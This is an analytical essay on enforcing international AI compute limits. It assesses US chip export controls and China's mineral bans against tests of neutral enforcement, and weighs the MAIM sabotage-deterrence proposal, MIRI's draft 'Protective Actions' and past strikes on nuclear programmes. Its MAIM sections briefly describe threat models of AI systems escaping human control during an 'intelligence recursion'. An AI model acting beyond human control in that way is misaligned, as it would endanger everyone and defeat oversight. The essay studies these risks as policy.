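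In an end-user check, American officials visit the buyer to confirm that it is a real business and that the chips are where they should be. They need the host government's cooperation. Under a policy of October 2022, if that government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Companies on that list need a licence for most American technology and seldom get one. The policy puts pressure on governments that obstruct inspections, but it can also punish a company that would have passed the check.

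The US applies its export controls to goods made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. If a factory in Taiwan uses American software or equipment to make a chip for a Chinese customer, the chip can need an American licence even if it contains no American parts and never enters the US, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. A factory that ignored the rule could lose access to the American tools it depends on.

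### From a wide lead to a share of the revenue

When the US introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, it said they would keep China from building advanced weapons, improving its military decisions and committing human rights abuses. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had recently described a broader aim, saying the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022). A state can pursue a lead for security reasons, but China could not satisfy that aim through good behaviour, whereas a control imposed in response to a violation could end once the violation stopped.

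The US acted alone at first. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, in October 2023 it extended the controls to less powerful chips and to more countries that might pass chips on. It also brought its limits on chipmaking equipment closer to those that Japan and the Netherlands had since adopted. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, which it could sell to China without a licence.

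In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 after all, because Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer. In July the government said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from permitted sales to China. President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent and settled for 15.

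A government can change its mind about a risk in three months, but a payment from Nvidia does nothing to stop a Chinese laboratory from using an H20 in a supercomputer. The arrangement's legal basis was also weak, because the export control law forbids fees for licence applications and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It raised little because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

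### The terms for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's processing performance by the Commerce Department's measure. This time the government would take a 25 per cent cut. Commerce set out the conditions in January in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

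Some of the conditions concern misuse. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from embargoed countries. A laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. But the laboratory must have its headquarters in the US, so China would have little reason to regard it as neutral.

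Other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for one. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. BIS says the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the US.

The cap therefore limits China's position relative to the US, but hardly limits what Chinese developers can do. If Nvidia sold 200,000 H200s in the US, it could sell 100,000 to China. On the assumptions used earlier, those 100,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. The cap would also rise with US sales, so both countries could speed up together.

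The conditions that BIS lists do not include a payment to the government, but they make one easy to collect. The new policy covers only exports from the US, and shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the US for testing. On 14 January, the day before the rule appeared, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, with exemptions for chips destined for American data centres.

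BIS presents the sales as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and that case is reasonable. By 2026 Nvidia had better chips than the H200, and China may invest less in its own hardware if it depends on American hardware. But the government also earns money from each sale, which makes the case harder to believe.

### Rules against evasion, and minerals

Controls are easy to evade if a banned company can buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. That October, China announced rare-earth controls that covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. China also planned to review exports case by case if the buyer would use them for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

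After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, the two governments agreed to a trade in which China suspended its new controls for a year and the US suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Commerce has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). The US had justified the rule as a way to stop evasion, and subsidiaries were still just as useful for evasion when it suspended the rule, but keeping the rule now risked leaving China's controls in place.

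China had used minerals in this way before. In 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers and weapons makers need. In December 2024, a day after the US added 140 more companies to the Entity List, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce. The Straits Times reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. The wider truce runs until 10 January 2027.

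These controls give China some protection against selective enforcement by the US, because China can threaten to withhold gallium. But the threat would work equally well if China had really broken an agreement.

The US also left a gap in its controls that wasn't part of any bargain. The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions for trusted destinations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries still needed a licence. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, believes these subsidiaries bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without one, "very likely at scale", according to The Standard's *US takes step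 to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

Commerce issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that subsidiaries needed a licence, and a spokesperson told reporters that the requirement had existed since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). If so, the buyers may have been breaking American rules for a year. The guidance still let data centres keep using the chips. An auditor who counted only penalties would miss that decision, though it probably reflected confusion more than favouritism.

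### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 Commerce released a rule against this, which took effect three days later. In the rule, Commerce says that Chinese access to large amounts of computing power could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

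One part applies worldwide and requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give companies from embargoed countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, which would take about a month to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between them. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

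The other part requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. Commerce says chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to end up with banned users. Commerce will consider how well each country controls its own exports and how closely it works with American officials, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face measures such as import restrictions.

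Companies headquartered in the US don't need this second licence if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian company build identical data centres in Johor. The Malaysian company must wait for a licence that Commerce may refuse, while Microsoft can start installing its chips. The exemption has a security rationale, because American officials can question Microsoft's managers and punish the company at home. But BIS could have offered it to any company that accepted the same reporting and inspections. That would probably have been about as safe, and American cloud companies would have gained less.

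WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the worldwide control has no exception for data centres run by American companies, although an earlier press account had suggested that they would be exempt if they blocked users from embargoed countries. Nvidia had lobbied against restrictions on remote access, and the rule also hurts companies in friendly countries. Israeli chip designers, for example, can't qualify as "authorized" under the rule's terms for chip factories and need separate approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

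The choice of countries is harder to assess. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the United Arab Emirates gets a presumption of approval, while the five countries get only case-by-case review. The UAE has promised enormous investments in the US and is building a giant data-centre campus with American companies. It may also have accepted stricter security than Malaysia has. The press account that predicted the wider exemption also listed Norway and South Africa, but neither is among the five, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If Commerce published the score that puts a country on the list and the steps for getting off it, Brazil could check whether it had been treated like the others.

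The Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce, directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of a split within the government and doubts that BIS had the authority for every part of the rule. BIS had advised that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and it had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which Congress hasn't passed.

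Domestic politics had much to do with the timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls on China, had resigned on 12 November after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years, and denies diverting any to China. Critics in Congress had accused the Commerce Department of doing too little about Chinese access to chips.

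The rule appeared three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If Trump had been using the controls only to get a friendly summit, his government would have waited a week. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, but it also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China's own rare-earth rules were designed to reach foreign factories in the same way, which weakens the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction.

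### When a control reaches the models

Controls on access to a finished model are harder to confine to their intended targets than controls on chips. In June 2026, an American directive on foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, led to both models being offline for everyone, including Americans, for 18 days.

The operator of an online service usually knows where customers connect from and how they pay, but not their citizenship. A company that has to exclude foreign nationals immediately may therefore have no reliable way to do it except by cutting off every customer. The restrictions can also apply to its own employees, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California as an export to that colleague's country.

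A restriction by nationality is also based on who people are rather than what they have done. Most foreign users of a model have no connection to a hostile government, and an American citizen can misuse the model just as easily. If the worry is a dangerous capability, restricting that capability for everyone who hasn't passed a check would be more even-handed and perhaps more effective.

Companies have few ways to contest such decisions quickly. Congress exempted action under the export control law from the usual public notice and comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review. A company can still ask officials for a licence or bring a constitutional claim, but a court could easily take longer than 18 days to decide that claim. An international body that could order a model offline would need a judge available within hours and a way to limit the order to the dangerous use.

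### The tests applied

The table applies four of the tests for neutral enforcement to each measure.

| Measure | Are similar cases treated alike? | Does it bind the enforcer? | What ends or eases it? | What does the enforcer gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 ban and reversal | No, officials banned and then allowed the same chip | No | A trade deal and a payment | 15% of sales |
| H200 terms | Largely, exporters face the same published conditions | No, American buyers come first | Meeting the conditions, then official discretion | A 25% tariff and a lead in chips |
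| Affiliates Rule | Yes on paper, but it is suspended | No | A trade truce | Access to Chinese minerals |
| November 2026 rule | Partly, it names five countries and favours the UAE | Partly, the worldwide control covers American data centres | A licence, or a change of policy | An advantage for American cloud companies |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | No, it sorted users by nationality | In effect, since Americans lost access too | The models returned after 18 days | No clear commercial gain |
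| Chinese mineral ban | No, it singled out the US | No | A trade truce | Bargaining power |

The results of the other tests are much the same for every row. The government that imposed the measure judged the facts itself, and no international court reviewed it. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but the US replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions. In most of these cases, proportionality is impossible to judge because the target hadn't broken an agreed rule, so there is no violation to weigh the measure against.

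### Is it fair to apply these tests?

The US has a good answer to most of this. Refusing to sell chips to China breaks no treaty, and every government decides which weapons and technologies to export. A country may reasonably treat an ally better than a military rival when the danger depends on who holds the technology. The US also can't apply a shared AI limit evenly, because no such limit exists. On this view, using the controls to bargain is ordinary diplomacy, and China does the same with its mineral exports.

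This defence works for the controls as national policy, but problems arise if the US later offers the same controls as a way to enforce a treaty. Suppose an AI council found that China had exceeded a compute limit, and the US stopped all chip sales to China. Chinese officials could point out that the US had already restricted chips when China had broken no rule, and had eased the restrictions in return for magnets and money. Other countries would find it hard to tell whether the new ban was a penalty for the violation or a bargaining move.

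A revenue share also gives the US a reason to overlook real violations by China. If the government took 25 per cent of $8 billion in yearly sales (an invented figure), a ban would cost it $2 billion a year, and it might ignore a violation to protect that income. The more common fear is that the US would punish China too readily because American companies would benefit. China would still have reason to fear false accusations when it bought little, but large purchases would give other countries reason to fear a cover-up.

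Despite its record of bargaining, the US might not bargain away a treaty penalty, since it would have more to lose by weakening a rule that also protected it. But its certifications for Pakistan in the 1980s suggest that it could. Members could reduce the risk by requiring exporting states to label each refusal as either national policy or a treaty penalty. Treaty penalties would start and end based on the same independent findings as the coalition's other sanctions. Any tariff or fee on chip sales between members would go into a common fund, perhaps the one that compensates countries for lost trade. The US could still refuse to sell China its best chips for its own reasons, but it would have to label that refusal as national policy rather than treaty enforcement.

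## Using sabotage or force

Sanctions can take months to hurt a state that may need only weeks to finish a forbidden training run. Some proposals therefore let other states disable the AI project by covert sabotage or, in extreme cases, military attack. Unlike sanctions, an airstrike can't be reversed if it turns out to have been a mistake.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in 2025. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might design weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and the rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them. The rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI. They would therefore threaten to disable the project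 before it succeeded, and each power would hold back because it expected the others to carry out this threat.

The danger would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that states could disrupt such a project today, because frontier AI needs large data centres that are hard to bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply is fragile. States would escalate in steps from covert sabotage to open attack, so that the target could back down at each one. Under MAIM, rivals would also discuss red lines, accept inspections, and build data centres away from cities.

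In the simplest form of MAIM, each power decides for itself whether a rival has gone too far, so neither the US nor China can veto a finding against itself, whereas both can under the MIRI draft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default if states agree on nothing else.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the nuclear version works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

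V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the cost of nuclear war, and I is the up-front cost of acting. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If π is 0.9, a prize of just over 12 is enough to tempt an attacker. If π is 0.1, the prize must exceed 910. Protecting the weapons needed to strike back therefore makes both sides safer.

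In the model's AI race, the loser can't strike back, because the winner dominates it in every field. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser is ruined too. Unlike in a nuclear standoff, waiting is therefore unsafe. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM isn't based on retaliation and describe it as pre-emption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But pre-emption works only while there is still time to act, so a nervous government has a reason to act early.

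### Red lines that nobody can see

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that MAIM has no red line as clear as a nuclear explosion. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that fully automated research would be a very late place to draw the line, and that a developer could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training.

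Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AIs designing their successors is a usable red line, and that most projections give rivals months or years to respond to it. They also think some ambiguity is useful. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies. This is a fair defence of ambiguity as a deterrent, but when the aim is to enforce a rule, ambiguity lets the enforcer decide after the fact whether a rival has broken it.

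The enforcer may also get the facts wrong. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives the example of American officials mistaking China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence. The enforcer could also miss a real bid, because chips and data centres reveal little about better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. More spying might not help, since a rival may suspect that the spies want to steal its methods.

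An honest government might often attack the wrong project, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the others. Only about 30 per cent of alarms will then be correct (0.04 ÷ 0.135). If the government thinks missing a real bid is nine times worse than sabotaging an ordinary project, it should act whenever the probability of a real bid exceeds 10 per cent. It will therefore act on every alarm, and about seven in ten of its targets will be innocent.

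MAIM's proponents hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would reduce such errors. MIRI finds this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but a policy that encourages states to act on their own assessments makes each error more likely to lead to an attack.

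### Delay, escalation and pretext

Sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games MIRI describes, the US and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress.

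The threat of delay alone is unlikely to deter a government that expects an enormous gain. Suppose a project costs 20 and success would be worth 100. The government will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has at least an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project for good. If success would be worth 1,000, sabotage needs a 98 per cent chance. MIRI fears that states would compensate for sabotage being too weak a deterrent by threatening targets unrelated to AI, which could easily lead to war.

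Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from researchers at RAND, an American think tank. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The threat could push developers towards less dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection. If a state carried on, the others would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify these steps, but the most serious would presumably involve force.

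The RAND researchers also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. Their argument requires outsiders to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial progress, which is hard when, as they themselves say, most frontier AI companies plan to automate AI research. Washington and Beijing could each describe the other's AI industry as a bid for dominance at almost any time.

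TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says that MAIM is designed partly to "maintain strategic advantage" and to "restrict the ambitions of rivals". These are a competitor's aims, though they don't prove that anyone would use MAIM as a pretext. An enforcer that wanted only to prevent a catastrophe would have to stop the same work in its own laboratories, and under MAIM only its rivals' ability to sabotage those laboratories would make it do so.

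Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI infrastructure more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience could make governments less tempted to strike first, but it wouldn't stop a state that had broken an agreed limit.

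### Protective Actions in the MIRI draft

MIRI's critique recommends red lines that outsiders can see earlier, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The MIRI draft sets such limits. Its Article XII lets members enforce them through "Protective Actions", which can include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

The draft allows sabotage or force when there is "credible evidence" that someone is violating its limits in order to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to. The target can be a member, a non-member or a private group. Because the draft presumes that unauthorised training is aimed at superintelligence, even a company that exceeded the ceiling by 20 per cent might be a legitimate target. The company's main protection would be the requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate.

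Any member may act alone and without a prior finding. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the action as a pretext to take territory, change a government or seize resources. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement naming the targets and the conditions for ending the action. The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed.

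The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action, and any member can contest one through the draft's ordinary dispute procedure, which can end in sanctions against the attacker. But the council decides by consensus, so the US or China could block a ruling against itself. The draft also forbids members to retaliate against "measured" actions. If the US wrongly bombed a data centre in Brazil, Brazil would have to convince a council on which the US had a veto that the attack wasn't measured.

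Scher and colleagues argue that states would use sabotage or force even without a written rule, and that a rule at least lets the parties set limits. One such limit is the requirement for a public statement, which reviewers could compare with what the attacker did.

The legal basis is weaker. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter allows it "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a capability that might be used later. The Charter also overrides other treaties. Members have arguably consented to Article XII in advance, but countries that never joined have not.

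### Which nuclear programmes states attacked

Both proposals rely on an individual state to decide whom to attack, and past attacks on nuclear programs give some idea of whom it would choose. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested statistically what made a state more likely to do either. The cases without an attack matter because a list of attacks alone would miss governments that wanted to strike but held back.

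Three things made a state more likely to attack another's programme: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and foreign policy interests that diverged from the attacker's. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter attackers, who accepted serious consequences if they thought the programme threatened them. In 2020 other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The effect of violent conflict is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.9 to 4.8.

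The three factors don't include whether the target had broken a rule, and rule-breaking can't explain many of the attacks. The first came during the Second World War, long before the NPT existed. In the 1980s Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr while the two countries were at war, though no international body had found Iran in breach of the treaty.

It can be sensible for a state to fear an enemy's bomb more than a friend's, because the enemy's is more dangerous. But the state's response then depends on who the target is. If states used force against AI projects in the same way, a hostile country would be at risk of attack even if it followed the rules, and a friendly one might break them safely. The comparison has limits, because attacks on countries without nuclear weapons are weak evidence of what the US and China would risk against each other.

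### When force is more than self-help

An attack is self-help if the attacker alone judges the threat and acts to protect itself. Four conditions would make it something closer to neutral enforcement:

- Someone other than the attacker has found a violation serious enough to justify force.
- Milder measures have failed, or could not work in time.
- The attack is aimed only at the forbidden project and ends when the project does.
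- A body that the attacker doesn't control reviews the attack afterwards and can order compensation.

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad meets the third condition best. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor before it began operating. Israel said Iraq wanted it to make bombs. But Iraq was an NPT member, and IAEA inspectors had found no violation. Israel had spent years trying to persuade France to stop helping Iraq, but the American ambassador to the UN, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

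Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council unanimously condemned it, with the US voting in favour. In Resolution 487, the Council described the attack as a serious threat to the IAEA's inspection system, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. The Council imposed no sanctions and Israel did not comply, so the condemnation had little practical effect.

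The value of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is still disputed. It removed one possible route to a bomb, but Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein might have pursued that programme anyway. Even so, bombing a state's declared facility gives it good reason to hide the next one.

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously declared that Iraq was in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The US and Britain argued that this revived the Council's authorisation of force from the 1991 war. Most other members disagreed. The two governments abandoned an attempt to get a new resolution and invaded Iraq in 2003.

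On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and said that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger weren't authentic. UN inspectors had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq was destroying them under supervision. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, said that the remaining tasks would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later and removed the Iraqi government. A British public inquiry concluded in 2016 that peaceful options had not been exhausted.

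### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA found Iran noncompliant. The finding concerned old traces of uranium, not a current weapons programme. Iran and the US were due to hold another round of talks on 15 June. Israel struck nuclear sites but also killed military commanders and hit targets unrelated to the nuclear programme. The US joined on 22 June, attacking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

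Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the damage was severe but that Iran could start enriching uranium again within months, while the Pentagon said the attack had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, inspectors could not confirm where this uranium was. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but by November Iran had still not let them into the three bombed ones.

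Israel and the US attacked Iran again in 2026. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026), an opinion article critical of the strikes, says that they hit Natanz on 2 March and that the IAEA confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of its underground plant. Grossi said inspectors had found no evidence of a programme to build weapons, and American officials suggested their immediate concern was Iran's conventional missiles. Iran was still a member of the NPT at the time.

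Dawn calls the attacks on safeguarded sites unprecedented, but Osirak was under IAEA safeguards too. By 2026 the safeguards at Natanz were also weaker in practice than on paper, because Iran had kept inspectors out after the first strikes. Dawn's main worry, that states may see no reason to accept inspections if inspected sites can still be bombed, is harder to dismiss. A government deciding whether to declare its AI data centres could have the same worry.

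| Case | Did others find a violation first? | Were milder measures exhausted? | Was the aim limited? | Did anyone independent review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | No | No, according to the US | Yes, one reactor | Yes, but without penalty |
| Iraq, 2003 | Yes, but most of the Council saw no permission for force | No, inspectors wanted months | No, it removed the government | A British inquiry, with no power over the US |
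| Iran, 2025 | Yes, but not of a weapons programme | No, talks were due | American strikes largely, Israeli strikes no | No binding ruling |
| Iran, 2026 | No finding of a weapons programme | Doubtful, UN sanctions had been back five months | No, missiles were a main concern | The US could veto any Council ruling |

None of the four cases meets every condition. In Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025, the attackers also used a real finding to justify an attack that the people who made the finding had not approved.

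### Writing the conditions into a treaty

An AI agreement could guard against this by separating a finding of violation from permission to use force. Before permitting force, a panel would have to find that the project was dangerous enough and that no milder measure could stop it in time. The panel would specify the facility and the measures allowed, and its permission would expire after a few days. If 1,000 H100s need about 23 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling, three days of deliberation would take only 13 per cent of that time.

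A state that discovered a project too late to wait for a panel could act first, provided that it handed over its evidence at once and paid compensation if the panel later found the attack unjustified. Even a sincere attacker would have to pay if it was mistaken, which should make governments more careful about acting on weak intelligence. A government that honestly expected human extinction would probably accept that risk, but one that mainly wanted to damage a competitor would have more to lose, particularly if the compensation covered the competitor's lost business.

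These rules would be most useful for protecting smaller countries. Permission from a panel wouldn't make it safe to bomb a data centre in the US or China, because both have nuclear weapons. The two countries would probably prefer to sabotage each other covertly, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even if nobody knows who carried out an attack. But a panel can't hold an unknown attacker to any of the four conditions, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

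## Choosing an enforcer

Inspectors, arbitration panels and compensation funds need somebody to appoint them, pay for them and act on their decisions. An independent UN agency could do this, or the US and China together, or a coalition led by one power. Technology could also take over part of the job by blocking violations automatically. (If states simply deter one another with sabotage, as under MAIM, there is no common enforcer to choose.)

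### An independent agency under the UN

Enemies who would not accept each other's word may still accept a neutral agency. Tastan Sevinc's *IAEA chief says US-Iran deal grants agency access to Iranian nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the US and Iran agreed in June 2026 on a memorandum that put the IAEA in charge of supervising Iran's nuclear commitments. The US and Israel had bombed Natanz again about three months earlier. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the agency's task was to verify facts, not to assess political intentions. The US had a stake in the deal, but it left the checking to an agency whose board includes countries friendly to Iran.

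Such an agency can't inspect a site if the host keeps it out. That month Iran was still refusing access to the bombed sites, according to Swissinfo's *El jefe del OIEA dice que hará falta una verificación nuclear*. Grossi had been able to say only that almost half of Iran's uranium stockpile was probably still underground at Isfahan, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026).

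If a country shut AI inspectors out of a data centre, a UN agency could report the refusal, but any response would depend on the Security Council, where the US and China have vetoes. At a hustings in London in May 2026, Grossi said that the UN was suffering a "crisis of confidence" and was absent from efforts to end the wars in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine.

Grossi was speaking as a candidate for UN secretary-general, and to be chosen he needed nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. In late November, Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) reported that he had come second in the latest straw poll and was running on reforms that looked favourable to President Trump. Analysts doubted that China and Russia would back him. Iran had already accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack in 2025 by repeatedly saying he couldn't be sure Iran's enrichment was entirely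 peaceful.

That was a fair account of what his inspectors knew, and his candidacy doesn't show that he slanted any finding. But an agency head who needs American and Chinese votes for his next job has a reason not to offend either government. An AI agency could bar its head from seeking any post those governments can veto, during the term and for some years afterwards.

Grossi also seems to have doubts about global control of AI. *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), an interview by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, says he opposes it and wants a practical approach based on common criteria, but both points are the agency's paraphrase. It quotes him as wanting to work with leading companies to get "certain minimum guarantees", which he compares to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Guarantees from companies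 could help with safety testing, but they couldn't stop a government that ordered a secret training run. Grossi is also a candidate who needs Washington's vote, and this view suits him, so it is weak evidence that inspections wouldn't work for AI.

A UN agency would be more likely to succeed if its members gave it a narrower job. It could count chips, check training runs and publish its findings, while members set the penalties in advance so that no later Security Council vote was needed. It would also need a reliable income. Gibbons and Herzog (2022) observe in *Durable institution under fire?* that the IAEA has growing responsibilities but a flat budget. A 1 per cent fee on a million AI chips a year, at the H100's 2025 price of about $31,000, would raise roughly $310 million a year, and neither great power would have to vote for it annually.

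### Joint control by the US and China

The US and China already have power that a new agency would have to build up. Together they could stop nearly any frontier project in a third country, and each has the engineers and spies to check on the other. Two governments can also agree more quickly than 190.

Other countries would have to accept the results. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), written from an Indian point of view, warns that the dialogue Washington and Beijing set up in September could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone. The two governments have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents but haven't said what counts as one. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The US and China could now define an AI incident between themselves and present their definition to everyone else as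 fact.

India also did not sign the September call for an international body, nor did Japan, South Korea or the UK. India has long argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't. The Tribune sees some hope for India in the rivalry between the US and China, because competing for markets will make it harder for them to collude and may lead them to offer better terms to countries in between.

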